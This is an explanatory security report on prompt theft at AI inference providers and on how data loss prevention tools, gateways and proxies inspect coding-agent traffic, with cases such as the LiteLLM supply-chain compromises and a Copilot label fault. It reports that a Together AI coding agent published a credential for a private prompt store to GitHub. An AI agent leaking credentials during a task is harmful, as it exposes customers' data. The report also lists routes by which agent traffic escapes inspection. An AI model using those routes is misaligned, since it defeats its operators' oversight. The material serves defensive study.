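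The most specific evidence of storage is a link posted in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app known outside China as Lark, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have found the rest elsewhere.

The link may have been opened for an innocent reason. An employee investigating Dragos's complaint could have searched the company's records for the eight characters, found the full link and posted it for colleagues. Even so, the search could only have worked if a copy still existed after 24 days. Dragos concludes that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but the evidence shows only that the full link had survived, which fits MiniMax's statement that it later deleted links. Feishu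 belongs to ByteDance, but many other companies use it, so the chat does not implicate ByteDance.

MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu message or the attempted code downloads, according to The News International.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter, which routes many developers' requests to these hosts, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its platform and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is usually one model served by one provider. OpenRouter also notified all customers who might be affected, and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

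Neither number measures how many providers broke their promises. The 125 endpoints include some that the researchers flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, and one provider can have many endpoints. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it dropped. KBY Technologies notes that neither company has confirmed whether these are the same three where Dragos found attackers.

Withdrawing ZDR eligibility protects only customers who have turned on the ZDR setting, because OpenRouter should no longer send their requests to those endpoints. Until then, customers had relied on OpenRouter's ZDR classifications, but OpenRouter was not running tests like Dragos's to check them.

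OpenRouter now plans to run the tests continuously and is adapting Dragos's method to do so. It is also checking network paths for requests that providers forward to other companies. Providers will have to give assurances and pass validation before their endpoints regain ZDR status. An assurance is another promise, so the value of this process will depend mostly on the tests.

송 reports that OpenRouter emailed users to warn that third parties might have read prompts and outputs sent to MiniMax's models, and advised them to replace any keys they had included. Atlas Cloud, a US provider, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had submitted as compromised. Both pieces of advice are sound even if MiniMax's explanation is true, because replacing a key is easy and nobody can show that only the links were copied.

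### Stored prompts at Together AI and Fireworks AI

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) disclosed an incident that began with prompts the company had stored on purpose. Together AI hosts other companies' models. During software testing, it had collected samples of customers' prompts to three of these models, mainly on four days in June and July 2026, and put them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

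One of Together AI's own coding agents then leaked a credential for the private repository that held the prompt samples. The agent was working on a public software project and included the credential in a change it published on GitHub. An automatic scanner detected the credential and the company reversed the change, but an outsider had already used the credential to download the samples. That person searched the prompts for more credentials and tested the ones they found, including five of Dragos's canaries.

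Together AI says it has no reason to believe that the intruder passed the samples on, and understands that they have been deleted. It has not said how it knows this. It hired forensic investigators and was still checking whether the samples contained real credentials or personal information.

The five canaries link the incident to the Dragos study, and the dates fit a theft that began in mid-July. Together AI may therefore be one of the three breached providers, although Dragos has not confirmed it. If so, "attackers inside the provider" covers both the attacker in the October case, who seems to have intercepted requests as they arrived, and the one who downloaded a collection that Together AI had made and then exposed.

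The difference matters for judging how useful ZDR is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarizes the study as showing that ZDR helped little. That is true for intercepted traffic, and apparently for MiniMax, but nobody could have downloaded Together AI's samples if the company had not kept them. Together AI now turns ZDR on by default for new accounts and advises customers with sensitive prompts to enable it. This advice implies, but does not directly confirm, that the company would not have sampled requests under ZDR.

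Fireworks AI, another company that hosts models for other businesses, was involved in two incidents that also concern users who may never have heard of it. A breach at Fireworks exposed chats from Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking app Notion. Cursor traced an attack on its own systems to an access key that it had issued to Fireworks and that an attacker had obtained from Fireworks' side.

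Cursor published the sequence of events on 13 November. The key opened a store of coding-agent sessions that the two companies shared. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, so Cursor was entitled to keep and train on them. A few contained credentials that nobody had removed, affecting fewer than 0.01% of customers. The attacker used these to get into other software services and then internal systems, and finally replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy. The malicious copy was available for about eleven hours, and at most 5,000 users could have received it.

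Cursor did not break a retention promise by storing these sessions. The attack worked because a large store of agent sessions will include some live passwords, even if almost all are harmless. A customer with no secrets in any session could still have received the malicious extension.

### What the evidence shows about the largest US developers

None of the published accounts attributes a theft to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. However, the accounts describe the tested services only as widely used, and the three breached providers remain anonymous. Without a list of the services and the number of prompts sent to each, readers cannot tell whether Dragos tested a company thousands of times without finding a theft or barely tested it.

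One finding concerns a large US provider, which Dragos did not name. After a single request to the provider's search endpoint, a service that looks things up on the web, its systems kept visiting a secret link for more than two months. Such a service is meant to open a link once, but the repeated visits mean that the address had entered some longer-lasting record, perhaps the list of pages that a web crawler revisits. The provider need not have stored the rest of the prompt, but keeping the link alone could expose a customer's private document if anyone with the link can open it.

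Another report involves Anthropic, but nobody has confirmed it. cside, which sells software for detecting AI agents, wrote that for a few hours on 5 June 2026 the Claude API appeared to return responses meant for other users. Anthropic's status page recorded "elevated errors on many Claude models" that afternoon but, when cside wrote, did not describe a data leak. Elevated errors are a different problem from misdirected responses, and cside has a commercial interest in concern about leaks. If the leak happened, ZDR would not have prevented it, because the wrong user would have received the text before the provider was due to delete it.

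A direct account with a large developer is likely to cause less trouble than a router's cheapest option. A direct request involves fewer companies, and no anonymous seller can win it by cutting the price. Large developers can also afford bigger security teams, though they are more attractive targets. But a direct contract covers only requests made through that account, not those that a tool such as Cursor sends to other hosts.

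### How much a silent canary proves

The Dragos study does not give a breach rate for the industry. It found three breached providers, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is closer to three out of 30 (10%) or three out of 300 (1%). Dragos is a security company that benefits from attention to its research, but its individual findings are well supported because Together AI, Novita and MiniMax have each confirmed facts that match them.

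The three providers in the study had been losing data for up to four months without knowing it, so another provider's statement that it is aware of no breach is poor evidence that none has occurred. To make the statement convincing, the provider would need to explain how it would have noticed a breach.

A customer could plant its own canaries, but would need many of them to conclude much from a lack of alarms. Suppose an attacker copies a provider's traffic for a fraction *f* of the time and later uses a fraction *u* of the keys it finds. A canary sent at a random moment then raises an alarm with probability *fu*. If the canaries are independent, the chance that none of *n* canaries raises an alarm is (1 − *fu*)ⁿ. If the attacker copies traffic 1% of the time and uses half of the keys, 100 canaries would miss the attacker about 61% of the time, while 1,000 would miss it less than 1% of the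 time.

Those figures are optimistic because an attacker's choices about which keys to try are not independent. An attacker who suspects a trap may avoid every key from the same source. One who wants source code or customer lists has no reason to try the keys, and if an attacker sells the stolen prompts, the alarm may not go off until months after the test has ended.

The same formula shows why a retention promise is especially hard to test. If a provider stores every prompt for a year but never opens the links or uses the keys, *u* is zero, and even two million canaries would trigger no alerts. Training on prompts would usually go unnoticed too, unless a model later repeated a planted secret to someone who used it. Canaries can therefore detect a provider that breaks its promise and acts on what it kept, but they cannot confirm deletion.

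## How data loss prevention tools inspect prompts

Customers cannot confirm what a provider deletes, so many organisations use data loss prevention (DLP) tools to stop sensitive data before it leaves the organisation. How well these tools work depends on how they recognise sensitive data and where they inspect the text. For example, even a perfect detector in the browser cannot inspect prompts that an agent sends from a terminal.

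### Patterns and checksums

Card numbers are the easiest to detect because they contain a checksum. The tool finds a run of digits of the right length, doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds up all the digits. A valid number gives a total divisible by ten. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. About one in ten random numbers passes, so a 16-digit order number sometimes causes a false alarm.

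Most kinds of secret have no such checksum, but many have a recognisable format. AWS access key IDs, for example, usually begin with "AKIA". *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a web traffic scanner with 134 rules for formats like this. Another 52 rules apply only if the service's name appears near the value.

Pattern matching cannot distinguish sensitive data from harmless data of the same type. According to *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), Google Cloud DLP and Microsoft's open-source Presidio treat any match to a known type of personal data as sensitive. They therefore treat a company's public helpline number the same as a patient's mobile number.

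### Entropy tests

Entropy tests look for strings that seem random, as most machine-generated keys do. The tool calculates *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each distinct character's share of the string. SecretSifter's default threshold is 3.5 bits per character. The made-up key `k7Qz9XmP2vLr` has twelve different characters and scores 3.58, which exceeds the threshold. The password `bluebird-42` scores 3.28, which falls below it.

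A string of *n* characters can score at most log₂ *n*, so no password shorter than twelve characters can reach 3.5, however random it is. The 40-character identifiers that the version-control system Git gives to saved changes are harmless, but they usually score higher than 3.5, and coding agents read them all the time.

### Matching an organisation's own data

Exact matching looks for particular values, such as those in an organisation's customer table. The organisation runs each value through a keyed hash function, which turns it into a code that is hard to reverse, and gives the tool the codes. If the function had no key, anyone who stole the codes could hash every possible phone number and look for matches. The tool splits each prompt into words and numbers, hashes them the same way and compares the results with the stored codes. It can require two fields from the same record, such as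 Baker and account number 44710932, so that the name Baker alone doesn't trigger an alarm.

An organisation could also register its live passwords this way. The tool would then catch `bluebird-42`, which the entropy test misses, and would rarely flag a harmless string. It would still miss unregistered passwords and any that a program had re-encoded before the agent read them.

Document fingerprints extend this idea to passages of text. Suppose the tool hashes every run of eight consecutive words in a confidential contract and keeps one hash in ten. If an agent's request includes a 60-word clause from the contract, the clause contains 53 eight-word runs, and about five should match a stored hash. A summary of the clause would probably not match any.

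Sensitivity labels rely on an earlier decision about a file. For example, someone marks a salary sheet "Confidential", and software then enforces the rules for that label. Microsoft says that a label in Purview, its data security and compliance suite, can also encrypt the file. An AI app can then return the contents only to a user who has the right to extract text as well as view it. But if someone copies the salaries into a plain text note, the note normally has no label.

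Data lineage tools record where data came from. If an employee exports salary data as `notes.csv`, a tool that logged the export can block the file without recognising its contents. This works only if the record is unbroken. Similarly, Purview's audit log can list the Microsoft 365 files that a supported AI app accessed during a conversation, along with their labels.

### Trained classifiers

Trained classifiers use the surrounding words to identify sensitive data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that can run on a laptop and marks text in eight categories, such as names, addresses and secrets. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", it marks the name and the address.

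Privacy Filter depends heavily on nearby clues to identify sensitive text. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic English text, its recall (the share of sensitive text it found) for secrets was 71% when a phrase identifying the secret came just before it, 42% when the phrase came after, and 36% without one. A bare token in a server log lacks the kind of clue found in a line such as `DATABASE_PASSWORD=bluebird-42`.

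A general language model can apply rules that an organisation writes in ordinary language. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested this with a 106-line policy that covers secrets, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the classifier. One model stopped 355 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 17 of 559 harmless ones. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B stopped only 64% with the same policy. The classifiers ran on Amazon Bedrock, so each prompt was sent to Amazon to check whether it could leave the organisation. An organisation can avoid this by running the classifier itself.

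### Where tools inspect the text

The table compares the usual points where a DLP tool can read unencrypted text. "Endpoint software" is often called an endpoint agent, although it doesn't have to use a language model.

| Inspection point | What it can read | What it can block | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension, or controls built into the browser | Text and files that a person submits in that browser | The submission | Only what a person submits to an agent on a web page |
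| Endpoint software | Pastes, uploads and other monitored activity on the device | Activities its rules cover | Only if it monitors the agent's program |
| Network proxy that decrypts traffic | Full requests from devices that trust its certificate | Any request it decrypts | Yes, if the agent's traffic passes through it |
| Cloud-service connector | Records that the AI service supplies | Usually nothing before the provider receives it | Agents whose activity the service records |
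| AI gateway | Full requests sent to the gateway, including tool results | Any request, or part of one | Yes, if the agent's settings point to it |
| Hook in the agent client | The user's prompt, a tool call or a tool result, depending on the hook | That step | Yes, in clients that support hooks |

A decrypting proxy impersonates the provider, with the organisation's permission. The organisation first installs the proxy's root certificate on its laptops. When an agent connects to the provider, the proxy presents a certificate issued in the provider's name, and the laptop accepts it. The proxy then decrypts the request, inspects it and sends it to the real provider over a second TLS connection. SecretSifter's desktop version includes a proxy of this type.

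A connector is mainly useful for finding leaks after they happen. If it shows that a password reached the provider, the security team can replace the password but can't take back the request.

PolicyGuard checks the user's prompt through a hook, a program that the agent client runs at a set point, in this case just before it sends the prompt. If the user types "fix the login bug" and the agent then reads `.env`, PolicyGuard checks the prompt but not the file. A hook that runs after each tool call could check the file too, if the client lets it withhold or change the result.

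### Which functions cover agents

Several of Purview's controls apply to chat windows. Its endpoint DLP can stop a user on a Windows computer from pasting card numbers into ChatGPT in a browser, or show a warning that the user can override. Microsoft's Edge for Business browser can also check text that employees enter into ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek.

Other Purview controls apply to agents, mostly those built with Microsoft's own products. Microsoft says Purview can block sensitive input to agents made in Copilot Studio before the agent starts. Purview can also check prompts in apps and agents built on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Microsoft (2025) scheduled a similar control for Microsoft 365 Copilot, including pre-built agents, for general release from late March 2026. These announcements describe checks on what the user submits, but most of a coding agent's context comes from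 files and tools.

cloudmagazin (2026) reported in May that Microsoft's new agent inventory and monitoring included custom Copilot Studio agents but not external agent frameworks. For Claude Code or Codex in a terminal, an organisation is therefore likely to need a proxy, a gateway or a hook, and even those miss some traffic.

LiteLLM's gateway can run checks, called guardrails, on any request that passes through it. Agents and chat apps both send their requests to the gateway through an API, so the same check can cover both. OpenAI's Privacy Filter can run in a gateway or in a hook, and accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once. An agent's context can be several times longer, in which case the organisation would have to split it.

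### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if secrets are rare. Suppose one request in 2,000 contains a live secret, and a detector catches 95% of those requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows the expected results for 200,000 requests.

| | Requests | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| With a live secret | 100 | 95 |
| Without one | 199,900 | 1,999 |
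| Total | 200,000 | 2,094 |

Only 95 of the 2,094 alerts (about 4.5%) are real, so a security analyst would check about 22 alerts to find one secret. If the detector caught every secret, the share of real alerts would rise only to 4.8%, so reducing false alarms helps much more. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag at most about one in 2,100 harmless requests.

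In PolicyGuard's tests, where about 40% of prompts should have been stopped, 95% of its alerts were correct. If only one prompt in 2,000 needed stopping and its error rates stayed the same, about 1.6% of its alerts would be correct.

An agent's long context makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless line in 100,000. It would flag about 0.1% of harmless 100-line prompts but nearly 5% of harmless 5,000-line contexts. The false-alarm rate for agents may therefore be far higher than a vendor's rate for typed prompts.

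False alarms are also more disruptive when the tool blocks requests instead of only logging them. If an agent reads a harmless identifier that looks like a key, the identifier stays in its history, so the tool may block every later request. The agent can't continue until someone removes the identifier or makes an exception.

### Repeated alerts

Resending the history multiplies false alarms as well as real ones. In the earlier example of a 40-request task, the client sent a password 37 times. If the agent read a harmless Git identifier at the same point and the detector mistook it for a key, the security team would receive 74 alerts, 37 for each string.

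Deduplication groups alerts about the same value. The tool stores a keyed hash of each value it flags and adds later matches to the existing alert. It shouldn't store the value itself, because the alert database would then contain the company's passwords. If every flagged value in the 200,000 requests appeared 37 times, deduplication would reduce the 2,094 alerts to about 57, of which two or three would be real.

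The share of real alerts would still be about 4.5%, because real and false alerts would fall by the same proportion. In practice, deduplication should improve that share. Developers who work on the same code read the same harmless identifiers, so an analyst who dismisses one can silence its alerts for everyone. A live password should stop causing alerts once someone has replaced it and removed it from the files.

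The tool should still redact or block all 37 copies, because the provider would receive the password if the tool missed even one.

### Measured accuracy on code and free text

Results from published tests of secret scanners vary widely, even for the same tool. *IssueGuard* (2026) tested two popular scanners, TruffleHog and Gitleaks, on GitHub issue reports, where people describe software problems in free text, much as they do in prompts. TruffleHog found 94% of the secrets, and 55% of its alerts were correct. Gitleaks found 90%, and 49% of its alerts were correct.

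Gorijala tested three scanners on code from one organisation's live websites. The test counted how many of 198 values each scanner found, though 40 of these were identifiers that are not secrets on their own. TruffleHog found 71 values (36%) and raised eight false alarms, while SecretFinder found 63 and raised 1,402. Gorijala's own scanner, SecretSifter, found 158 and raised 24, but Gorijala developed some of its rules knowing which types of credential the organisation used.

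Small differences in the text can determine whether a scanner detects a secret. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), TruffleHog found no AWS keys when they appeared alone but found all of them next to their companion secret. This is defensible because an AWS key ID is of little use without that secret. Gitleaks had a less defensible weakness, as it missed keys followed by any of eight characters, out of sixteen tested, that often follow a key in real code.

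False alarms are also common in ordinary code. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular GitHub repositories, or about 37 and 64 per repository. An agent exploring one of these repositories could trigger many false alarms in a single session.

By OpenAI's own figures, its Privacy Filter had 96.5% recall on CredData, a collection of code with labelled credentials, and about 75% of the text it marked was part of a secret. Scores for trained detectors can be too high if the same examples appear in the training and test data, as *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found with SecretBench, another dataset.

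Outside tests of Privacy Filter on personal data have produced much lower scores than OpenAI's. OpenAI reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.96 on a large synthetic dataset. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured 0.587 on 100 synthetic samples. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages:

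| Detector | F1 score | Recall for the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes none of these detectors. Their test covers 51 types of personal data, many of which the simpler tools were not built to find, so it demands more of the tools than most companies would. It still shows that pattern matching alone is a poor way to find medical or religious information. Newer language models would probably score higher, but they are expensive to run on every request.

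None of these tests used requests recorded from agents in real use. TruffleHog's recall ranged from 36% on website code to 94% on issue reports, so an organisation can't safely assume that a published figure applies to its own agents. It would need to label a sample of its own requests and measure missed secrets and false alarms.

### The risk of putting every prompt in one place

The main objection to central inspection is that it creates a valuable target. An attacker who controls a company's AI gateway can read every request that passes through it, and often gets the keys to the company's provider accounts too. The same concern applies to other DLP systems that keep copies of prompts, such as Purview, which stores prompts and responses from supported AI apps in users' mailboxes, where investigators can search them.

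Inspection can itself expose secrets. LiteLLM (2026) reported in March that if a custom guardrail returned the full request data, the gateway could log API keys in plaintext. Administrators could see the keys in spending records, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system might see them too.

Some gateways are also poorly protected. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) scanned about 3,000 internet-reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, so the share among all gateways may be lower.

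Attackers compromised LiteLLM's software twice in 2026. On 24 March, someone published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials from the machines that installed them. The attack did not affect the company's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its code.

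The October attack did reach the Docker images. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a configuration file that contained a master key for one of LiteLLM's internal agent systems. Someone committed the file to a public repository on 27 May. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system, where they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. They used this and other stolen tokens to publish version 1.107.0 through LiteLLM's own release system on 21 October.

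The malware in this version ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that it took passwords, cloud credentials and the provider keys stored in the gateway's database. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could also load further code from a remote server. LiteLLM's accounts of the two attacks do not report theft of prompts, but an attacker who can run code on a gateway could read the prompts passing through it.

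Defenders of gateways can reply that removing the gateway would not remove the risk. The provider already receives all these prompts in one place. Without a gateway, provider keys may be spread across hundreds of laptops, and the same malicious package could infect any laptop that installed it. A security team can protect one gateway more easily than hundreds of laptops and replace its keys more quickly after an attack.

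A company that waited a day before installing new versions of LiteLLM would have avoided both attacks. LiteLLM withdrew the October version from PyPI in under two hours and from the Docker registries within about two hours and forty minutes. The malware sent its data to web addresses that imitated LiteLLM's, so a firewall that allowed the gateway to contact only approved providers should have blocked the transfer. A gateway can also inspect requests without storing their text, so that an intruder can take only the requests that pass through while they have access.

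Running the detector on each laptop avoids collecting prompts in one place, but the company has to keep the software working on every machine, and a user or an agent with enough permissions may be able to turn it off. A gateway that stores no prompts is probably better for most companies with many agents, as long as someone maintains it carefully. A small team with no one to maintain a gateway may be safer with a local hook.

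## What existing security controls fail to detect

Most security controls look for unusual activity. But when an agent sends a salary sheet to the company's model provider, an approved program is sending its usual kind of traffic to an approved address under a valid account. The table compares the signs that normally raise an alarm with how the agent's request looks from outside.

| What the control checks | What usually raises an alarm | The agent's request |
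|---|---|---|
| Destination | An unfamiliar address or one with a bad reputation | The provider's usual address |
| Program | Unknown software | An agent that the IT department installed |
| User | A login from a new country or at an odd hour | The employee's own account, in working hours |
| Volume | Several gigabytes leaving at night | A few hundred kilobytes, much like the previous request |

No volume limit could detect the password `bluebird-42`, which adds only eleven bytes to a request. A customer table is larger, but agents resend their history, so their ordinary traffic is heavy and uneven. A limit low enough to catch the table would also flag many long tasks.

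Companies also use tools that watch for misuse by insiders. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) notes that the standard definitions of insider threat, including those of the US agencies CISA and NIST, depend on access, not intent. An agent with an employee's permissions therefore fits the definition even when it is only trying to help. But these tools usually compare people with their own past behaviour. A clerk who opens 300 files in ten minutes stands out, but the same activity may be routine for a coding agent and so go undetected.

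### Agents outside the browser

A browser control that stops staff from submitting card numbers to chatbots does not inspect requests that an agent sends from a terminal. For example, when a support engineer asks an agent why a payment failed, the agent may read a log that contains the customer's card number and send it to the model provider without passing through the browser.

Microsoft's *Close the gaps* describes what each of its DLP layers misses. The browser layer is the most precise for prompts. The endpoint layer covers USB drives, the clipboard and printing, but it can't read the encrypted requests that a third-party add-in sends to an API. Only the network layer handles programs that never use a browser. A company with the browser and endpoint layers but no gateway or hooks therefore can't read what a terminal agent sends.

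Even a company with a network proxy can miss some sessions of an agent it knows about. Claude Code can run agents in the background, under a supervisor process that all of a user's terminals share. Anthropic warns that this process takes its network settings from the terminal that started it. If a developer sets the proxy address only in a different terminal, the background agents bypass the proxy without an error message. Their requests then go straight to the provider, unless the firewall blocks direct connections. Administrators can prevent this by putting the proxy address in Claude Code's managed settings, which apply to every session.

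### Clients that reject a decrypting proxy

Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates on a built-in list and reject the substitute certificate that a decrypting proxy presents. According to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps pin certificates to guard against interception.

A refused connection leaks no data, but if an employee complains that the app has stopped working, the help desk may exempt the provider's domain from decryption. The app and every other program that contacts the domain will then work, but the proxy can record only that a connection took place. If someone later asks the app to summarise a folder that contains a salary sheet, the proxy passes on the salaries without inspecting them. OpenAI's solution is for the company to add its own certificate to the app's list and distribute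 the change to the devices it manages.

Claude Code does not have this problem on most machines because it accepts a decrypting proxy if the company's root certificate is in the operating system's store. Installations that run on older versions of Node.js, the software beneath many agents, can't read that store and need an extra setting. Craft, which makes an agent app, describes a confusing version of the same fault, in which the app's browser pane works behind a decrypting proxy but the agent's own requests fail because the two parts trust different sets of certificates. Anthropic notes that three parts of one edition of its desktop app don't all find the company's proxy in the same way. Loading a web page in such an app therefore doesn't test the part that sends the context.

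### Agents that run in the cloud

A developer might use a phone to assign a bug to a Claude Code cloud session hosted by Anthropic. The session downloads the repository to Anthropic's infrastructure, where the agent finds an old database password in the repository's history. The company's proxy, firewall and laptop software have no record of the transfer because neither the code nor the password passed through the company's network or laptops.

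Anthropic also supports self-hosted environments, where the session runs inside the company's network and the company can monitor the machine. For sessions the provider hosts, the company has to limit which repositories the agent can open beforehand or examine whatever records the provider supplies afterward.

### Personal accounts on an approved domain

An employee whose company account has reached its usage limit may sign in to the same website with a personal account. Both accounts use the same domain, so a firewall rule that allows one also allows the other, even though the provider may train on data from the personal account.

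Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how a company can block accounts from organisations it hasn't approved. The company's proxy adds a line to each request that lists the organisations it permits, and Anthropic refuses requests from any other organisation's account. The check covers API keys as well as web logins, so it also applies to coding agents. It is available to Enterprise plans and to organisations that use the API console. OpenAI offers a similar restriction for ChatGPT, but people can also use ChatGPT without logging in, which the company has to block separately. Microsoft's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) shows that Microsoft's network service can add the required lines for ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub.

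All of these restrictions require the proxy to decrypt the traffic, so exempting a pinned app from decryption to get it working also lets employees use personal accounts again. The restrictions also don't apply to requests that bypass the proxy, such as those from a home computer. Anthropic's documentation for a government edition of Claude states that a request without the added line "is not restricted". Claude Code's forced-login setting helps on company machines, but PromptArmor's *How to prevent use of Claude personal accounts in your org* points out that nothing stops employees from opening accounts with their own email addresses.

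Many organisations have AI policies that they lack the technical controls to enforce. Coker reports that in BlackFog's survey of security leaders, 98% had a policy on AI use, but only 54% could block or restrict unapproved tools. Another 35% had a written rule about what employees must not enter into prompts but no technical means of enforcing it.

### Reworded text and images

Pattern matching, exact matching and fingerprinting can all miss sensitive information once a model has summarised it. For example, an HR manager asks an assistant inside the company's email system to summarise a pay review, and the summary reads "senior engineers in Leeds earn about a fifth more than those in Hull". The manager pastes the summary into a note, which a coding agent later reads and sends to a different provider. All three methods miss the sentence because it contains no salary, no name and no eight-word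 run from the original document.

Darinor's *How AI Agents Exfiltrate Data* (2026) argues that a DLP tool that looks for known patterns, such as card numbers or the hashes of particular documents, will miss "paraphrased strategy, reworded contracts, and inferred salary ranges". The argument is sound but incomplete, and Darinor gives no measurements. When an agent writes a summary itself, its provider has normally received the original document already, and a gateway could have caught it then. Rewording defeats the tool mainly when the original took a route that nobody inspected, as in the HR manager's case.

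If an agent translates a confidential English contract into German, a fingerprint of the English text will not match the German file. Passwords and account numbers are easier to detect after translation or summarisation, because a translator or summariser that includes them usually copies them exactly.

A text scanner can't detect the name and address in a screenshot of a customer's account page unless the image is first converted to text. Microsoft's endpoint layer can do this, but a company's gateway may not. Ordinary attachments can also go undetected. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, warns that Purview's checks on Copilot prompts do not yet cover files that users upload or link to.

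### Records that are harmless until combined

Suppose only one of a company's 2,000 employees is an engineer in Lisbon who joined in March. An agent planning a project reads a staffing note ("the Lisbon engineer who joined in March is away until June"), a calendar marked "clinic" every Tuesday, and an invoice from an oncology practice. No single document both names the employee and gives a diagnosis, but anyone who reads all three can work out who is ill and roughly with what.

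The context window makes this more likely because it brings together information the company keeps in three separate places. A gateway also has a better chance of detecting it than older tools had, since all three documents appear in the same request. But the gateway would need data showing that only one Lisbon engineer joined in March, which is in the staff database and not in the request. If the agent reads the documents in separate sessions, even a tool with access to the staff database would need to retain the earlier documents.

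### Logs that record only a connection

A typical firewall log might show that a laptop sent 212 KB to a provider at 10:42. It doesn't show whether the data contained a login page or a customer table, or which file it came from. In the BlackFog survey, 62% of respondents could identify the users or departments that sent data to AI tools, but fewer could identify the types of data sent.

Logs inside business applications can record an agent's actions as an employee's. In an example from Darinor, a browser agent logged in as an employee called Alice copies 300 customer records a minute. The audit trail shows that Alice exported a report, which she may truthfully deny if an investigator asks her about it.

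### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Some failures occur even when a company has bought the right control and configured it correctly. Microsoft 365 customers can set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes emails and documents labelled "Confidential" from Copilot, the suite's built-in AI assistant. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the rule should work, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

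In early 2026 the rule did not work for two mail folders. Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts, which Microsoft attributed to a "code issue". Customers reported the behaviour on 21 January. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft logged the fault on 3 February and began to deploy a fix within three hours. On 20 February, according to TechInformed, the fix had reached most of the affected environments but not all. The fault therefore lasted at least 13 days, and about a month for the customers who got the fix last. Microsoft has not disclosed when the fault began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

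Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", because Copilot returned only emails that the user had written. It also said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot is supposed to exclude protected content. McMahon reports in *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* that a notice about the fault appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England, and that the NHS said no patient information had been exposed.

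This is a fair answer to the concern that colleagues could read each other's mail, and the harm is further limited because Microsoft already hosted the emails. But the customers' rule restricted what Copilot could process, not who could read the result, and that rule failed. The policies were intact only in that nobody had changed the settings. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had moved any data out of organisations or whether sensitive information had crossed internal boundaries.

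The customers' own DLP reports would have been little help, since a rule that doesn't run records no violations. Somebody had to notice a summary that should not have existed. Customers can check for such faults by regularly repeating the Project Bunny test with a labelled message in every folder, because a test with one message in the inbox would have passed the whole time this fault was present.

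Labels also have gaps by design. Content that a label excludes from Copilot in certain Office apps can remain available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*.

### Working out what an agent sent

Suppose a security team learns on Friday that a developer's agent explored configuration files on Tuesday. The firewall log shows 40 requests to the provider, but not what they contained. The team needs to know the contents to decide which keys to replace and whether to notify anyone of a breach.

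If the team has only the connection log, it must assume that the agent sent every secret it could read. That might mean 60 keys, including some used by services that will stop if someone replaces the keys carelessly. A transcript of the session might show that the agent opened one file with three keys in it. Without that record, replacing every key the agent could read is the safe choice, though it takes time and may cause an outage.

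If an agent queried a database of 90,000 customers and received 30 rows, the company needs to know which 30 customers' personal data went to the model provider. Without that record, it can't judge the risk to those people or show a regulator that the other 89,970 were unaffected. The GDPR lets the company notify the regulator before it has all the details and supply the rest in stages. HIPAA is stricter because it presumes a breach, and a hospital that has only a connection log will struggle to rebut that presumption.

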